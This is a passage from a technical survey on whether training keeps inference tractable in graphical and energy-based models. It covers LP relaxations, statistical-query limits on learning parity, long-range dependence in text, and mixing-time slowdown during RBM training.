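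Equal weights give the right answer under exact inference. The relaxation, however, can split every node evenly between its two labels and collect half of each reward, for a total of 5, compared with 4 under exact inference. No other weights get all three inputs right and also make the relaxation tight. To get all three right, every weight must be at least three quarters of every other. If the best pair has weight w and a reward of 4w, the other two pairs then have rewards of at least 2.25w each, so the split collects at least 4.25w, half the total. Weights of (10, 1, 1) make the relaxation tight on every input, but they always pick the first pair, which is wrong for two of the three inputs.

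Kulesza and Pereira also show that errors in approximate inference can drive training away from good parameters. They use loopy belief propagation, which applies the recursion for trees to a graph with cycles. In their four-node model, the correct output is the sign of α + β, where α and β are the fields on two kinds of node, but belief propagation returns the sign of α + 1.089β. For a certain pair of training examples, belief propagation gives the desired output on both with weights (1, −1). They ran the perceptron, which corrects the weights after each mistake as if inference were exact. Starting from zero, it changed the weights by (−0.05, +0.05) on each pass through the data, so it kept moving further from the solution.

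With the LP relaxation, the same learning rule makes a bounded number of mistakes if some weights make the relaxation correct on every example by a margin. The relaxation searches all the real labellings and some fractional ones. When it fails, a fractional solution has outscored the correct labelling, and the update penalises that solution. Other approximations may lack this property. If a short Gibbs chain never visits a region to which the model gives high probability, that region does not affect the gradient, so training has no signal to correct the error.

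### Stable instances

A second explanation for tight relaxations lies in the data. If the best labelling is far better than its rivals, it stays the best after small changes to the weights, and many algorithms can find it. Hunter Lang, David Sontag and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan made this precise in *Optimality of Approximate Inference Algorithms on Stable Instances* (2017), for models in which each node has a cost for each label and each edge adds its weight to the total cost if its two ends have different labels. An instance is (2,1)-stable if the same labelling stays the unique optimum when any of the edge weights shrink by up to half. They prove that the LP relaxation is exact on every such instance.

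*Block Stability for MAP Inference* (2018) compares this theory with stereo vision, where the task is to infer the depth of each pixel from two photographs. On a real instance, the relaxation's answer looked much like the exact one, while a labelling that only met the best known worst-case guarantee, an objective value within a factor of two of the optimum, looked very different. Slightly perturbing the weights also left the solution largely unchanged, which suggests that the instance is at least partly stable.

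Full stability is a strict requirement, so *Beyond Perturbation Stability* (Lang, Reddy and colleagues, 2021) assumes only that an instance is a stable one with noise added. It proves that the relaxation approximately recovers the stable instance's best labelling. The paper's search algorithm found stable instances close to several real ones from computer vision.

These results show that some practical instances differ measurably from the worst case, but not that training caused the difference. A photograph with clear edges might give a stable instance even with hand-set weights. The theory also assumes that every edge in the graph favours agreement, whereas training can produce couplings of both signs. Like the other experiments on tightness, these predate today's large generative models and concern only the most likely configuration.

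### Training inside a fast-mixing set

For sampling, the closest result is a guarantee in Domke (2015), *Maximum Likelihood Learning With Arbitrary Treewidth via Fast-Mixing Parameter Sets*. It requires a convex set of parameters in which a Markov chain provably mixes fast. Each training step runs the chain to draw samples, estimates the likelihood gradient from them, and takes a gradient step. If the new parameters fall outside the set, the algorithm replaces them with the nearest point inside.

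Domke proves that, with high probability, this finds parameters almost as good as the best in the set. The total number of chain steps needed to come within ε of the best log-likelihood grows roughly as 1/ε³. With a penalty on large parameters, the number needed to come within a distance ε of the best parameters grows roughly as 1/ε².

His example is a 4 by 4 grid of Ising spins. Limiting every coupling to between −0.2 and 0.2 satisfies Dobrushin's condition, and projecting onto the set means clipping any coupling outside that range. For a modest accuracy, the theorem requires 46 gradient steps, 1,533 samples per step and 561 single-spin redraws per sample, or about 40 million redraws in total for a model with 65,536 configurations. The run ended closer to the optimum than the theorem guarantees, so the bound is pessimistic.

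The guarantee applies when the designer imposes tractability by projecting the parameters onto an easy set. Suppose two spins with no other neighbours agree 73% of the time in the data. The best coupling is 0.5, but if the projection clips it to 0.2, the model makes them agree only 60% of the time. The projection would not have been needed if training had stayed among easy parameters on its own. Domke's theorem does not cover training without the projection. He notes that practitioners often add penalties to encourage fast mixing, which suggests that they do not expect training to produce it otherwise.

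### Estimating parameters from averages

Hardness results for training itself complicate the argument. In a fully observed Ising model, the likelihood depends on the data only through how often each spin is +1 and how often each pair agrees. These averages determine the parameters, but *Hardness of parameter estimation in graphical models* (Bresler, Gamarnik and Shah, 2014) proves that no efficient algorithm can recover the parameters from them in general, unless RP = NP, because such an algorithm could also be used to approximate the partition function of the hard-core model.

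The connection comes from a standard identity. If H(m) is the largest entropy (a measure of spread) that any distribution with averages m can have, then

$$\log Z(\theta)=\max_m\,\big[\theta\cdot m+H(m)\big].$$

The slope of H at m is −θ(m), where θ(m) are the parameters that produce the averages m. Anyone who could compute the parameters from the averages could therefore use this slope to climb to the maximum and obtain log Z.

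The theorem shows that, for some sets of averages, every efficient trainer misses the right parameters. The parameters it returns instead might also be hard, so the theorem does not imply that efficient trainers only reach easy parameters. Approximate inference must, however, break down during training for these averages. The log-likelihood of a fully observed model has no local maxima below the global one, so a trainer with accurate gradients would reach the maximum if the maximum is not too far away. The trainer must therefore either stop early or continue with wrong gradients, and if it continues, nothing keeps it among easy parameters.

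The theorem also assumes that the trainer sees only the averages. *Computational Implications of Reducing Data to Sufficient Statistics* (2014) describes a class of models whose parameters are "quite easy" to estimate from the individual samples but intractable to estimate from the averages, even though the averages contain all the statistical information about the parameters.

### Learning without inference

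Training can also bypass the partition function. Pseudolikelihood, which the statistician Julian Besag introduced in the 1970s, replaces the probability of a whole configuration with the probability of each spin given all the others. For an Ising model, it maximises the sum over the data of

$$-\sum_i\log\Big(1+e^{-2x_i(\sum_j J_{ij}x_j+h_i)}\Big).$$

This expression contains no Z, and computing it takes one pass over the couplings. If the data come from an Ising model, the estimates approach its true parameters as the data grow. Guy Bresler in 2015, and Adam Klivans and Raghu Meka in 2017, gave efficient algorithms with guarantees for learning sparse Ising models with bounded couplings, without assuming correlation decay. These guarantees therefore cover antiferromagnetic models past the threshold where sampling becomes NP-hard in the worst case.

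In the hard-core model, for example, a node whose neighbours are all out of the independent set is in the set with probability λ/(1 + λ). Dividing the number of nodes in the set by the number that could join it therefore gives an estimate of λ. *Parameter Estimation for Undirected Graphical Models with Hard Constraints* (2020) proves that a single independent set is enough. On any sequence of graphs with bounded average degree, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of nodes. This holds at λ = 1 on graphs of maximum degree 6, where approximating Z is NP-hard in general.

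In this example the hardness comes from the graph, which the learner is given in advance, and training finds only one number. The Ising algorithms are a stronger objection because they also learn the graph. But they still need fair samples from the hard model, and no efficient method can draw those from the parameters in every case. This leaves open whether real data ever resemble such samples.

*More data means less inference* (2011) also avoids intractable inference when training for structured prediction, provided the inputs are varied enough. Domke observes that even when pseudolikelihood and related methods recover the right parameters, inference in the resulting distribution is typically still intractable. These methods never run the inference algorithm during training, so the optimistic argument that it pushes parameters towards easy instances cannot apply to them.

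Ordinary language model training also never requires computing the probability of a rare event, or fairly sampling the beginnings that could have led to a given ending. Training a diffusion model doesn't require posterior samples either. If the weights of these models make such inference easy, the cause must be something other than the need to perform it during training.

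## What gradient training cannot learn, and why that differs from hard inference

Another argument for tractability is that a gradient carries little information about the data. Each training step averages some quantity over examples, and the average includes sampling noise. Structure in the data that barely changes any of these averages cannot influence the weights. If the structure of distributions with hard inference were always of this kind, training could never reach them.

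Theorists have good evidence that gradient training misses some distributions. The weak link is the assumption that these are the ones with hard inference.

### Statistical queries and parity

Learning theorists idealise gradient training as statistical query (SQ) learning. The learner never sees an individual example. It chooses a function φ that gives every possible example a number between −1 and 1, and receives the average of φ over the data distribution, with an error of at most τ, the tolerance:

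$$v\in\big[\,\mathbb{E}\,\varphi(x)-\tau,\;\mathbb{E}\,\varphi(x)+\tau\,\big].$$

Gradient descent roughly fits this description because the gradient of the log-likelihood is an average over the data. With M independent examples, the sampling error is about 1/√M, so 10,000 examples correspond to a tolerance of about 0.01.

Parity defeats such learners. The parity distribution on n variables with values +1 and −1 is uniform over the configurations with an even number of −1s:

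$$p(x)=\frac{1+x_1x_2\cdots x_n}{2^n}.$$

For n = 3, the parity distribution allows (+,+,+), (+,−,−), (−,+,−) and (−,−,+). Any two of these variables behave like independent fair coins. In general, any n − 1 of the variables do, so only a query that depends on all n can distinguish it from fair coins.

One query is enough for a learner who knows which variables to multiply. Suppose instead that the constraint applies to a secret subset S and the other variables are fair coins. The average of φ then differs from its average under fair coins by exactly

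$$\hat\varphi(S)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_x \varphi(x)\prod_{i\in S}x_i .$$

The squares of these differences sum to at most 1 over all subsets, so at most 1/τ² subsets can change the average by more than τ. With τ = 0.01, each query rules out at most 10,000 subsets. Since 100 variables have about 10^30 subsets, the learner would need about 10^26 queries.

This bound requires no unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. Averaging over examples loses the information needed to find S, but the task is easy for an algorithm that can use individual examples. Each example shows that the number of −1s inside S is even, which is a linear equation modulo 2. Slightly more than 100 examples usually determine S, and a computer can solve the equations almost instantly.

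### Local indistinguishability and conditional mutual information

*Unlearnable phases of matter* (Kumar, Zou and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of result to a broad class of distributions from physics. The paper calls two distributions locally indistinguishable if every function of a few variables has almost the same average under both, but some function of many variables tells them apart. For functions of l variables, the averages may differ by at most about exp(−n^(1−c)/l), where c is a small constant. The even-parity and odd-parity distributions are one such pair.

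To find more pairs, Kumar and colleagues use conditional mutual information (CMI). Suppose region B separates regions A and C. The CMI, written I(A:C|B), measures how much knowing A improves predictions of C for someone who already knows B. It often decays exponentially with the size of B:

$$I(A\!:\!C\,|\,B)\;\lesssim\; e^{-|B|/\xi}.$$

The distance ξ is the Markov length. *Universal Scaling of Conditional Mutual Information in Classical Stochastic Dynamics* (2026) describes exponential decay as an approximate Markov property. Variables more than a few Markov lengths away add almost nothing to a prediction based on the nearer ones.

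CMI and ordinary correlation can behave in opposite ways. In a line of strongly coupled Ising spins, distant spins are correlated, but the CMI is zero because one spin influences another only through those between them. In the parity distribution with n above 2, no two variables are correlated. But if A and C are the two ends of a row and B is everything between them, the CMI is one bit however long the row is, because A and B together determine C.

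A distribution p with long-range CMI always has a partner that looks the same on small contiguous regions. To construct it, draw A and B from p, and then draw C using B alone:

$$q(A,B,C)=p(A,B)\,p(C\,|\,B).$$

This q agrees with p on A and B together and on B and C together, but under q, C depends on A only through B. For the parity distribution, q describes independent fair coin flips. Kumar and colleagues also prove a converse for variables in a line. If two distributions agree closely on every interval of some length proportional to n but differ overall, at least one of them has long-range CMI. In two dimensions, the converse can fail when B is a ring around A.

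### The theorem and the local-query assumption

Their main theorem assumes that each query depends on only a few variables. Suppose the data come from a mixture of two locally indistinguishable distributions in unknown proportions, and let δ be the largest difference between the two distributions' averages on such queries. The answers to Q queries with tolerance τ contain at most Qδ/(4τ) of information about the proportions. For a million queries, τ = 0.01 and δ = 10^-20, this is less than a trillionth of a bit.

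A second bound concerns noisy gradient descent. If two networks start from the same random weights and train on the two distributions, the probability of any event involving the weights after T steps differs between them by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{T}}{2\sigma},$$

where γ is the learning rate and σ the size of the noise added at each step. The two training runs are practically identical, so the network can at best learn a mixture of the two distributions.

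The result applies to whole phases, which are families of distributions that short, locally reversible random processes can turn into one another. Kumar and colleagues show that such processes preserve local indistinguishability, so the difficulty does not depend on a finely tuned example.

They also prove a positive result for variables in a line with a finite Markov length ξ. The learner cuts the line into intervals of length proportional to ξ log n, estimates the joint distribution of each neighbouring pair of intervals, and multiplies the results. It uses at most about n^(2xξ+1) queries, where x must exceed 2. For n = 100, this bound is above 10^10 when ξ = 1 and above 10^42 when ξ = 5, so the guarantee has little practical value unless the Markov length is very short.

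The negative theorem assumes that queries are local, but a neural network's gradient can depend on every variable. Kumar and colleagues defend the assumption partly by noting that, in practice, networks tend to learn simple local features before global ones. For recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward, they show that the gradient is a sum of local terms if the memory fades fast enough.

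Their more general defence is inductive. A randomly initialised network starts close to an MRF in which each weight function involves only a few variables. While the model keeps this form, its log-probability is a sum of local terms, so its average log-probability is almost the same under both locally indistinguishable distributions. If the loss is smooth enough, the gradients are almost the same too. When one of the distributions is a local MRF, training on the other should follow the same path towards that MRF.

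The argument is incomplete because Kumar and colleagues assume without proof that the model stays close to a local MRF throughout training. They consider this natural when both the starting point and the local partner have that form.

Another proof, for parity, allows queries of any kind. It hides n constrained variables among 2n and shows that finding them takes 2^n queries, up to a polynomial factor. Extending this result to the parity of all the variables assumes that every hidden subset is equally hard to learn by training. This is plausible if the architecture treats all positions alike, but less so for convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring positions first.

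### The toric-code experiment

Kumar and colleagues tested their prediction on the toric code, which protects quantum information from errors. Its qubits lie on the edges of a square grid whose opposite sides are joined, and each node has a check on the four qubits around it. A bit-flip error on one qubit flips the checks at both ends of its edge, so the number of violated checks is always even.

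They trained networks to reproduce the pattern of violated checks on a 7 by 7 grid, which has 49 binary variables, at a range of error rates. For each rate, they generated 100,000 samples and trained for 400,000 steps on batches of 128.

Below an error rate of about 0.11, deeper convolutional networks came closer to the true distribution. Above that rate, the networks missed the parity rule and produced odd and even numbers of violated checks equally often. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's log-probability falls below the true distribution's on average, stayed at or above log 2, about 0.69. That is the value expected for a model that misses only the parity, because it gives half its probability to impossible patterns and so gives each possible pattern half the probability it should. Recurrent networks and transformers gave similar results.

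The parity rule holds at every error rate, so it alone can't explain the sudden change at 0.11. When errors are rare, violated checks mostly occur in close pairs, and a network that learns this local pairing has little more to learn to get the parity right. Above the threshold, no method can tell which violated checks belong together, which is also why error correction fails there. Even above the threshold, a person who counted the violated checks in a few dozen samples would notice that the number was always even.

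A simpler model shows how the gradient disappears. Start with the parity distribution and flip each variable independently with probability r, so that r = 0 gives parity and r = 1/2 gives fair coins. If training adjusts only r, the loss and its slope are

$$L=\log\frac{2}{1+(1-2r)^n},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r}=\frac{2n(1-2r)^{n-1}}{1+(1-2r)^n}.$$

At r = 0.1 and n = 100, (1 − 2r)^n is about 2 × 10^-10 and the full slope is about 5 × 10^-8. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step changes r by 5 × 10^-10. At r = 0.4, closer to the fair coins where training would typically start, the slope is about 10^-67.

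In this one-parameter model every sample gives the same slope, so an optimiser that magnifies small gradients could still follow it. In a full network the gradient varies between samples, and a batch of 128 has a sampling error of about 9% of the per-sample standard deviation. That error would normally be much larger than a slope this small.

### Ways around the limit

A recurrent network did learn the toric-code distribution above the threshold when Kumar and colleagues initialised it to represent the parity distribution. The network could therefore represent the toric-code distribution, even though training from a random start failed to reach it.

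Small batches are another way around the limit, at least in theory. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time can learn anything that an efficient algorithm can learn from samples, including parity, though they concede that there may be no obvious practical reason to use it this way. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, show that what training can learn also depends on numerical precision. With sufficiently precise gradients, training can simulate any sample-based learner at any batch size, but if the batch is large relative to the precision, it can learn only what statistical-query algorithms can. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their reduction to statistical queries does not hold for small batches. Their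 experiment used batches of 128, so it supports the prediction for ordinary training but is not a strict instance of the theorem.

Networks can also learn parities of a few variables. Barak and colleagues trained various networks to compute the parity of k out of n input bits (*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, 2022). On small instances, the networks succeeded after about n^O(k) steps, close to the lower bound for statistical queries. The number of possible subsets grows quickly with k, from 161,700 for 3 variables out of 100 to about 10^29 for 50. The loss barely moved for most of training and then dropped abruptly, although the weights had been improving steadily, so a flat loss curve is weak evidence that a structure is unlearnable.

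Whether gradient training can learn a global rule depends partly on whether the data include intermediate steps. Even the parity of all the variables becomes learnable if the data include the running products y₁ = x₁, y₂ = y₁x₂, y₃ = y₂x₃, …, each written next to the variable it uses. Each new product depends on only two earlier values, so a query on three variables reveals the rule. The longer sequence has a very short Markov length, and the positive theorem of Kumar and colleagues applies to it.

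### Learnable distributions and tractable ones

Although parity is the standard example of an unlearnable distribution, inference in it is trivial. A sampler can toss n − 1 fair coins and set the last variable so that the number of −1s is even. Each variable is −1 with probability 1/2. Fixing some of the variables leaves the others as fair coins, except that the last free variable is determined by the rest. A computer can do all of this instantly for a million variables.

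Inference can also be hard in models that are learnable. Pseudolikelihood uses only averages over the data, and given fair samples it can recover sparse antiferromagnetic Ising models past the threshold where inference becomes hard.

Learnability and tractability can therefore occur in any combination:

| | Inference is easy | Inference is hard in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable from noisy averages | Variables in a line with a short Markov length | Sparse antiferromagnetic Ising models past the threshold |
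| Not learnable from noisy averages | Fair coins with a parity constraint on a secret subset | One of these Ising models beside a separate set of coins with a secret parity constraint |

The example in the last cell is artificial because it only combines two unrelated difficulties. Distributions based on one-way functions may provide more natural examples.

The argument for tractability fails because the upper right cell is not empty. Even if the local-query assumption is correct, training only keeps the model close to MRFs whose weight functions each involve few variables. These MRFs include all Ising models, even those used in the hardness proofs. The limits on gradient training therefore exclude some distributions with global constraints but still allow many for which inference is hard.

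### Long-range dependence in text

Measurements suggest that real text does not have a finite Markov length. A finite Markov length would help both learning and inference, because an algorithm could in principle cut the text into blocks and answer many questions with a recursion from block to block.

The mutual information between two symbols measures how much knowing one helps to predict the other. Lin and Tegmark (2016) proved in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* that it decays exponentially with the distance between the symbols in any probabilistic regular grammar, a process with a finite number of internal states. In a context-free grammar, where phrases can nest inside phrases, it can decay as a power law, which is much slower over long distances.

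Mutual information in real text decays slowly with distance. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) reports that in natural languages it falls from about 2 bits at distance 1 to between 0.1 and 0.5 bits at distance 512. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured it between characters in a large collection of web pages and found that it fell roughly as the distance to the power −0.12 over at least a hundredfold range of distances. They caution that correlations can extend further than the direct dependencies that cause them.

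CMI is a better test of direct dependence. Let h(C) be the average number of bits needed to encode the next symbol when the previous C symbols are known. The saving from doubling the context,

$$h(C)-h(2C),$$

is exactly the CMI between the next symbol and the more distant half of the context, given the nearer half. The true h is unknown, so researchers estimate it from the losses of trained language models.

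In the web text that Scheibner and colleagues studied, the estimated code length kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, though for poetry it seemed to level off. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) extended such measurements to contexts of up to roughly 100,000 tokens in books and scientific documents. With four models, the reduction in code length from each doubling of context fell as a power law with an exponent between 0.27 and 0.38. At an exponent of 0.3, the reduction shrinks by only 19% with each doubling. Program code and formal proofs did not follow a single power law. In program code, the reduction stayed flat up to about a kilobyte of context and then declined.

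Slow decay could occur even if distant words don't affect each other directly. Scheibner and colleagues point out that a hidden variable shared by the whole document, such as its topic, could produce a similar effect, because a reader can identify it more precisely as the text goes on. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) gives a similar explanation, in which the predictor gradually infers the text's effective grammar. But Lufkin and colleagues found that shuffling chunks of the earlier text made it less useful for prediction, which a topic alone would not explain. Part of this drop may have occurred because the shuffled text was unlike anything the models had trained on.

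Averages seem to limit how much context a model learns to use. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that a model can use words n positions back only once there is enough data for the correlations at that distance to stand out from sampling noise. In their two datasets, one of simple stories and one of Wikipedia articles, the correlations fall roughly as 1/n^0.9, so doubling the usable context takes about three and a half times as much data. They used this and the decay of the conditional entropy to predict how fast the loss falls as data increase, with no fitted parameters, and the predictions matched their trained models. Their tests reached only a few tens of tokens, far short of the contexts current models use.

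Text still differs from parity because its CMI shrinks with distance, whereas the CMI of the parity distribution stays at one bit. Long-range CMI can also come from simple relations between a few distant words, such as a character's name appearing in the first and last chapters. Kumar and colleagues expect architectures that can connect distant positions directly, such as transformers, to be able to learn these relations. In their experiment with a related error-correcting code, convolutional networks made the largest errors near the point where CMI decays as a power law, so slow decay may still make learning harder.

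These measurements estimate CMI from the losses of trained language models, so they would not reflect any parity-like rule in text that gradient training cannot find. They can reveal long-range structure that the models have learned without ruling out long-range structure that they haven't.

Long-range dependence in text does not imply hard inference either. Context-free grammars can produce power-law correlations, yet a standard dynamic program computes the probability of a sentence under such a grammar in time proportional to the cube of the sentence's length. The same recursion can sum over all the ways of filling a gap of known length. The measurements rule out a short Markov length, which would be one simple reason for inference to be easy, but a trained language model could still have other structure, such as nested phrases, that makes it easy.

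## How sampling slows in energy-based models as they are trained

No general argument settles whether training keeps inference easy, so measurements on trained models are important evidence. In restricted Boltzmann machines, researchers save the weights at intervals during training and record how many steps a Gibbs sampler takes to become nearly independent of its starting state. They find that sampling slows as the model improves, sometimes so much that training stops working properly.

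### The cost of accuracy in small models

Dabelow and Ueda followed two numbers through training. The loss Δ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the target distribution. The autocorrelation time τ, roughly the number of successive samples worth one independent sample, measures the cost of sampling. If g(n) is the average covariance between a visible unit's value now and its value n steps later, then

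$$\tau = 1+2\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{g(n)}{g(0)}.$$

If successive samples are independent, τ is 1.

Most of their targets were small enough to compute the loss exactly. One was the distribution of measurement outcomes for a chain of quantum spins in its lowest-energy state (20 spins, judging by the entropies they list). Another consisted of 5 by 5 black-and-white images with a fixed 15-pixel hook at a random position, where each of the other ten pixels was white with probability 0.1. Only 25,600 of the 33.6 million possible images contain the hook. A third target placed crude digits at random positions in 5 by 7 images. They also trained RBMs on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, for which they could only approximate the loss.

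Early in training, the RBM learned how often each unit is on. The loss fell while τ stayed at 1, because the units were still nearly independent of one another and each step gave a fresh sample. A model with independent units can't bring the loss below the target's total correlation,

$$C=\sum_i H(x_i)-H(x),$$

where H(xᵢ) is the entropy of unit i on its own and H(x) is the entropy of the whole configuration. For the hook images C is 4.53. To do better, the RBM had to learn which units go together, and from then on τ rose as the loss fell. Eventually the loss stopped improving or even increased, while sampling continued to slow. Depending on the run, the cause was too few hidden units, overfitting, or Markov chains too short to give accurate gradients.

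Over the whole of training, the two numbers obeyed a bound of the form

$$\Delta\,\tau^{\alpha}\;\gtrsim\;c,$$

with c close to the total correlation. In most of the examples α was about 1/2, so halving the loss makes sampling about four times as expensive. For the hook images, taking c = 4.53, a loss of 0.45 requires a τ of about 100, and a loss of 0.045 requires about 10,000. Dabelow and Ueda chose α and c to match their data and support the bound with heuristic arguments, so it is an empirical regularity and could fail for other targets.

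The result was very different when Dabelow and Ueda measured the spins of the same quantum state along another axis. There, α was between 6 and 8. At α = 7, halving the loss makes sampling take only about 10% more computation. They interpret a large α as a sign that the target resembles the distributions that RBMs represent naturally.

Poor training does not explain the tradeoff. The curve of loss against τ hardly depended on the learning rate, the batch size, the number of training samples or the number of hidden units, as long as training was stable. Better gradient estimates lowered the loss but also raised τ, in line with the same bound. For images of only four or five pixels, Dabelow and Ueda could train with the exact gradient, and they still found the tradeoff, with α between about 1/3 and 3/5.

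A large τ also does not imply that inference was hard. With 16 hidden units, Z is a sum of only 65,536 products, so exact inference took little compute even when the Gibbs sampler mixed slowly.

The relation looked similar on MNIST, but the evidence is weaker because a chain stuck among similar images can appear to move freely, which makes τ look much smaller than it is. Dabelow and Ueda discarded measurements in which independent chains disagreed by more than 5%, but this check misses cases where all the chains get stuck in the same place. They suggest stopping training once τ exceeds what the model's intended use allows. This keeps sampling fast enough for that use, but the model fits the data less well.

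### Phase transitions during training

The slowdown has a known mechanism, which is clearest in a model with a single hidden unit. Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models*, consider data made of N spins that tend to match either a pattern ξ of +1s and −1s or its exact opposite:

$$p_{\text{data}}(v)\propto\exp\Big(\frac{\beta}{2N}\Big(\sum_i\xi_iv_i\Big)^2\Big).$$

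If β is below 1, the tendency is too weak to matter when N is large, and the configurations form one broad group. If β is above 1, they form two groups, one around ξ and one around −ξ. The model is an RBM whose hidden unit takes real values with a normal distribution, and summing over that unit gives

$$p_{\text{model}}(v)\propto\exp\Big(\frac{1}{2N}\Big(\sum_iw_iv_i\Big)^2\Big).$$

The model therefore fits the data exactly when each weight is √β times the matching entry of ξ.

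Training starts from small random weights. Their component along ξ grows exponentially, while the other components stay about the same. If q is the average of the squared weights, the correlation between two spins in the model is approximately

$$\langle v_iv_j\rangle\approx\frac{w_iw_j}{N(1-q)},$$

which diverges as q approaches 1. At that point the model's single group of configurations splits into two. This is a continuous phase transition, like the one at which a cooling magnet acquires a direction.

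A perfect fit has q = β. If the data form two groups, β is above 1, so a training run that starts near q = 0 has to pass through the transition at q = 1 to reach a good fit. A model that stayed below q = 1, where sampling is easy, would miss the most obvious feature of the data, the split into two groups. With four groups arranged in two related pairs, the model goes through two transitions, first splitting into two groups and later into four.

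To look for the same events in ordinary RBMs, Bachtis and colleagues decompose the weight matrix into a sum of simple patterns:

$$W=\sum_\alpha w_\alpha\,u_\alpha\bar u_\alpha^{\top}.$$

Each term couples one pattern of visible units, u, to one pattern of hidden units, ū, and the singular value w is the strength of the coupling. Early in training, the visible patterns line up with the data's principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. This alignment is temporary because the model later learns better patterns.

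For units with values 0 and 1, the theory predicts a transition when a singular value reaches 4. Bachtis and colleagues trained RBMs on MNIST, photographs of celebrities' faces and human genetic variants. The first transition came at a singular value of about 4.45 for MNIST and 5.25 for the genetic data. They had expected the biases to raise the threshold slightly. At the transition, the samples' variance along the first pattern rose sharply, and it rose more for higher-resolution images, as expected at a true phase transition. The next patterns behaved similarly, each with a peak at a singular value near 4.

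An RBM that has passed the first transition is also outside the region where Tosh's theorem guarantees fast mixing. The theorem requires the product in its condition to be below 4, but this product is at least the square of the largest singular value, which is at least 16 after the transition.

Near a transition the sampler slows because many units vary together and are only weakly pulled back towards their average. Bachtis and colleagues found that the relaxation time around the first transition grew in inverse proportion to the distance from the critical point, as the theory predicts. They infer from the variances that sampling slows similarly at the later transitions. Béreux, Decelle and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Training and Sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, describe the result as a sharp peak in the mixing time whenever the model encodes a new direction. An earlier study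 on MNIST, described below, had found steady growth, but it compared models at widely spaced stages of training and could easily have missed narrow peaks.

The slowdown at the critical point is fairly mild. With the exponents that Bachtis and colleagues use, the relaxation time there grows only as the square root of the number of units, so a model with a hundred times as many units takes ten times as long to relax. Sampling can become much slower once the groups have separated, because a Gibbs sampler then has to pass through very improbable configurations to get from one group to another. In the two-group model, the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of units.

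### Mixing times longer than the training chains

The sampler that slows down during training is usually the same one used to estimate the gradients. Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane (2021), in *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, measured how this affects training. They trained RBMs with 500 hidden units on MNIST for about 200,000 updates. At each update, they estimated the gradient by running Markov chains from random starting points for k steps, with k between 10 and 10,000. They then measured how long chains started from noise took to agree with chains started from training images in the saved models.

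This time exceeded 10 steps after about 1,000 updates, 500 steps after about 10,000 updates, and 10,000 steps after about 100,000 updates. Published work typically used chains of around ten steps, so Decelle and colleagues conclude that most earlier RBMs were trained on gradients from chains far from equilibrium.

Once the mixing time exceeds k, the number of sampling steps per update, the weights come to depend on the sampling procedure. The model produces its best images about k steps after a random start, and further sampling makes them worse. With k = 10, Decelle and colleagues got acceptable digits after ten steps, but much longer runs produced too many 1s. Contrastive divergence, which starts its chains from training images, did worse. The model it trained with ten steps per update had a high estimated likelihood but couldn't produce a single recognisable digit from a random start.

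These results complicate the idea that training adapts the parameters to the inference algorithm. The weights adapted to a ten-step sampler in that ten steps were enough to produce a plausible digit, but ten steps did not give a fair sample from the distribution the weights define. For most of training, sampling took more than 100,000 steps to reach that distribution, considerably longer than in models trained with long chains.

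In 2019 Erik Nijkamp and colleagues used the same effect to generate images, with convolutional networks as energy functions. They start every chain from noise, run it for the same small number of steps in training and in use, and treat this short chain as the image generator. Sampling therefore takes little compute by design, as it does in an autoregressive model. Béreux and colleagues accept that the method can generate good images but object that the distribution defined by the energy function moves far from the data, so the weights no longer reliably reflect the data's structure. The generator's output also depends on the starting distribution and the number of steps, but not on the partition function.

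Tulinski, Cocco and colleagues (2026), in *Spherical Boltzmann machines*, analyse a model simple enough to show when insufficient sampling spoils training. The units form a vector x of fixed length, with ‖x‖² = N, and the energy is

$$E(x)=-\tfrac12\,x^{\top}Wx.$$

The partition function depends only on the eigenvalues of W, so inference is far easier than in a general Ising model. Training estimates the gradient from a persistent chain, which continues from one update to the next. Tulinski and colleagues derive equations for this process when N is very large. The derivation is heuristic, but the equations agree with their simulations.

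They find that if the chain samples below a critical rate relative to the weight updates, training settles on the wrong weights however long it runs. Below that rate, the largest eigenvalue of W grows past its correct value before falling back. The model's divergence from the truth drops almost to its best value and then rises, so stopping early helps. Stopping early brings no benefit when the chain has time to equilibrate at every update. Tulinski and colleagues saw a similar overshoot in Boltzmann machines trained on protein sequences.

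A strong enough penalty on large weights keeps their model from splitting into separate groups, and sampling stays fast. But the samples then spread almost evenly over the sphere and show hardly any of the data's structure, even if the weights still line up with the data. Domke's projection onto a fast-mixing set involves the same compromise.

Süleymanoğlu (2026), in *Thermodynamic Regulation of Finite-Time Gibbs Training in Energy-Based Models*, proves that an RBM's sampler freezes if the total input to every unit grows without limit while the temperature stays fixed. A unit with an input of 10, for example, takes its less likely value about once in 22,000 redraws. The theorem assumes this growth, and Süleymanoğlu does not claim that it happens in typical training runs. Süleymanoğlu proposes adjusting the temperature according to how often units change value, which gave a larger effective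 number of independent samples than a fixed temperature in tests on MNIST. But raising the temperature flattens the distribution, so the samples no longer come from the model that the weights define at the original temperature.

### Why fitted models lie near critical points

Before these experiments, physicists had noticed that models fitted to data often lie close to a phase transition. Iacopo Mastromatteo and Matteo Marsili argued in 2011 that the fitting itself makes this likely, because models near a critical point are easier to tell apart.

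In the two-group model, the data affect the estimate of β only through the quantity f = (Σξᵢvᵢ)²/2N. The Fisher information, which measures how precisely samples can pin down a parameter, is then the variance of f. For large N and β below 1 it is approximately

$$I(\beta)=\frac{1}{2(1-\beta)^2},$$

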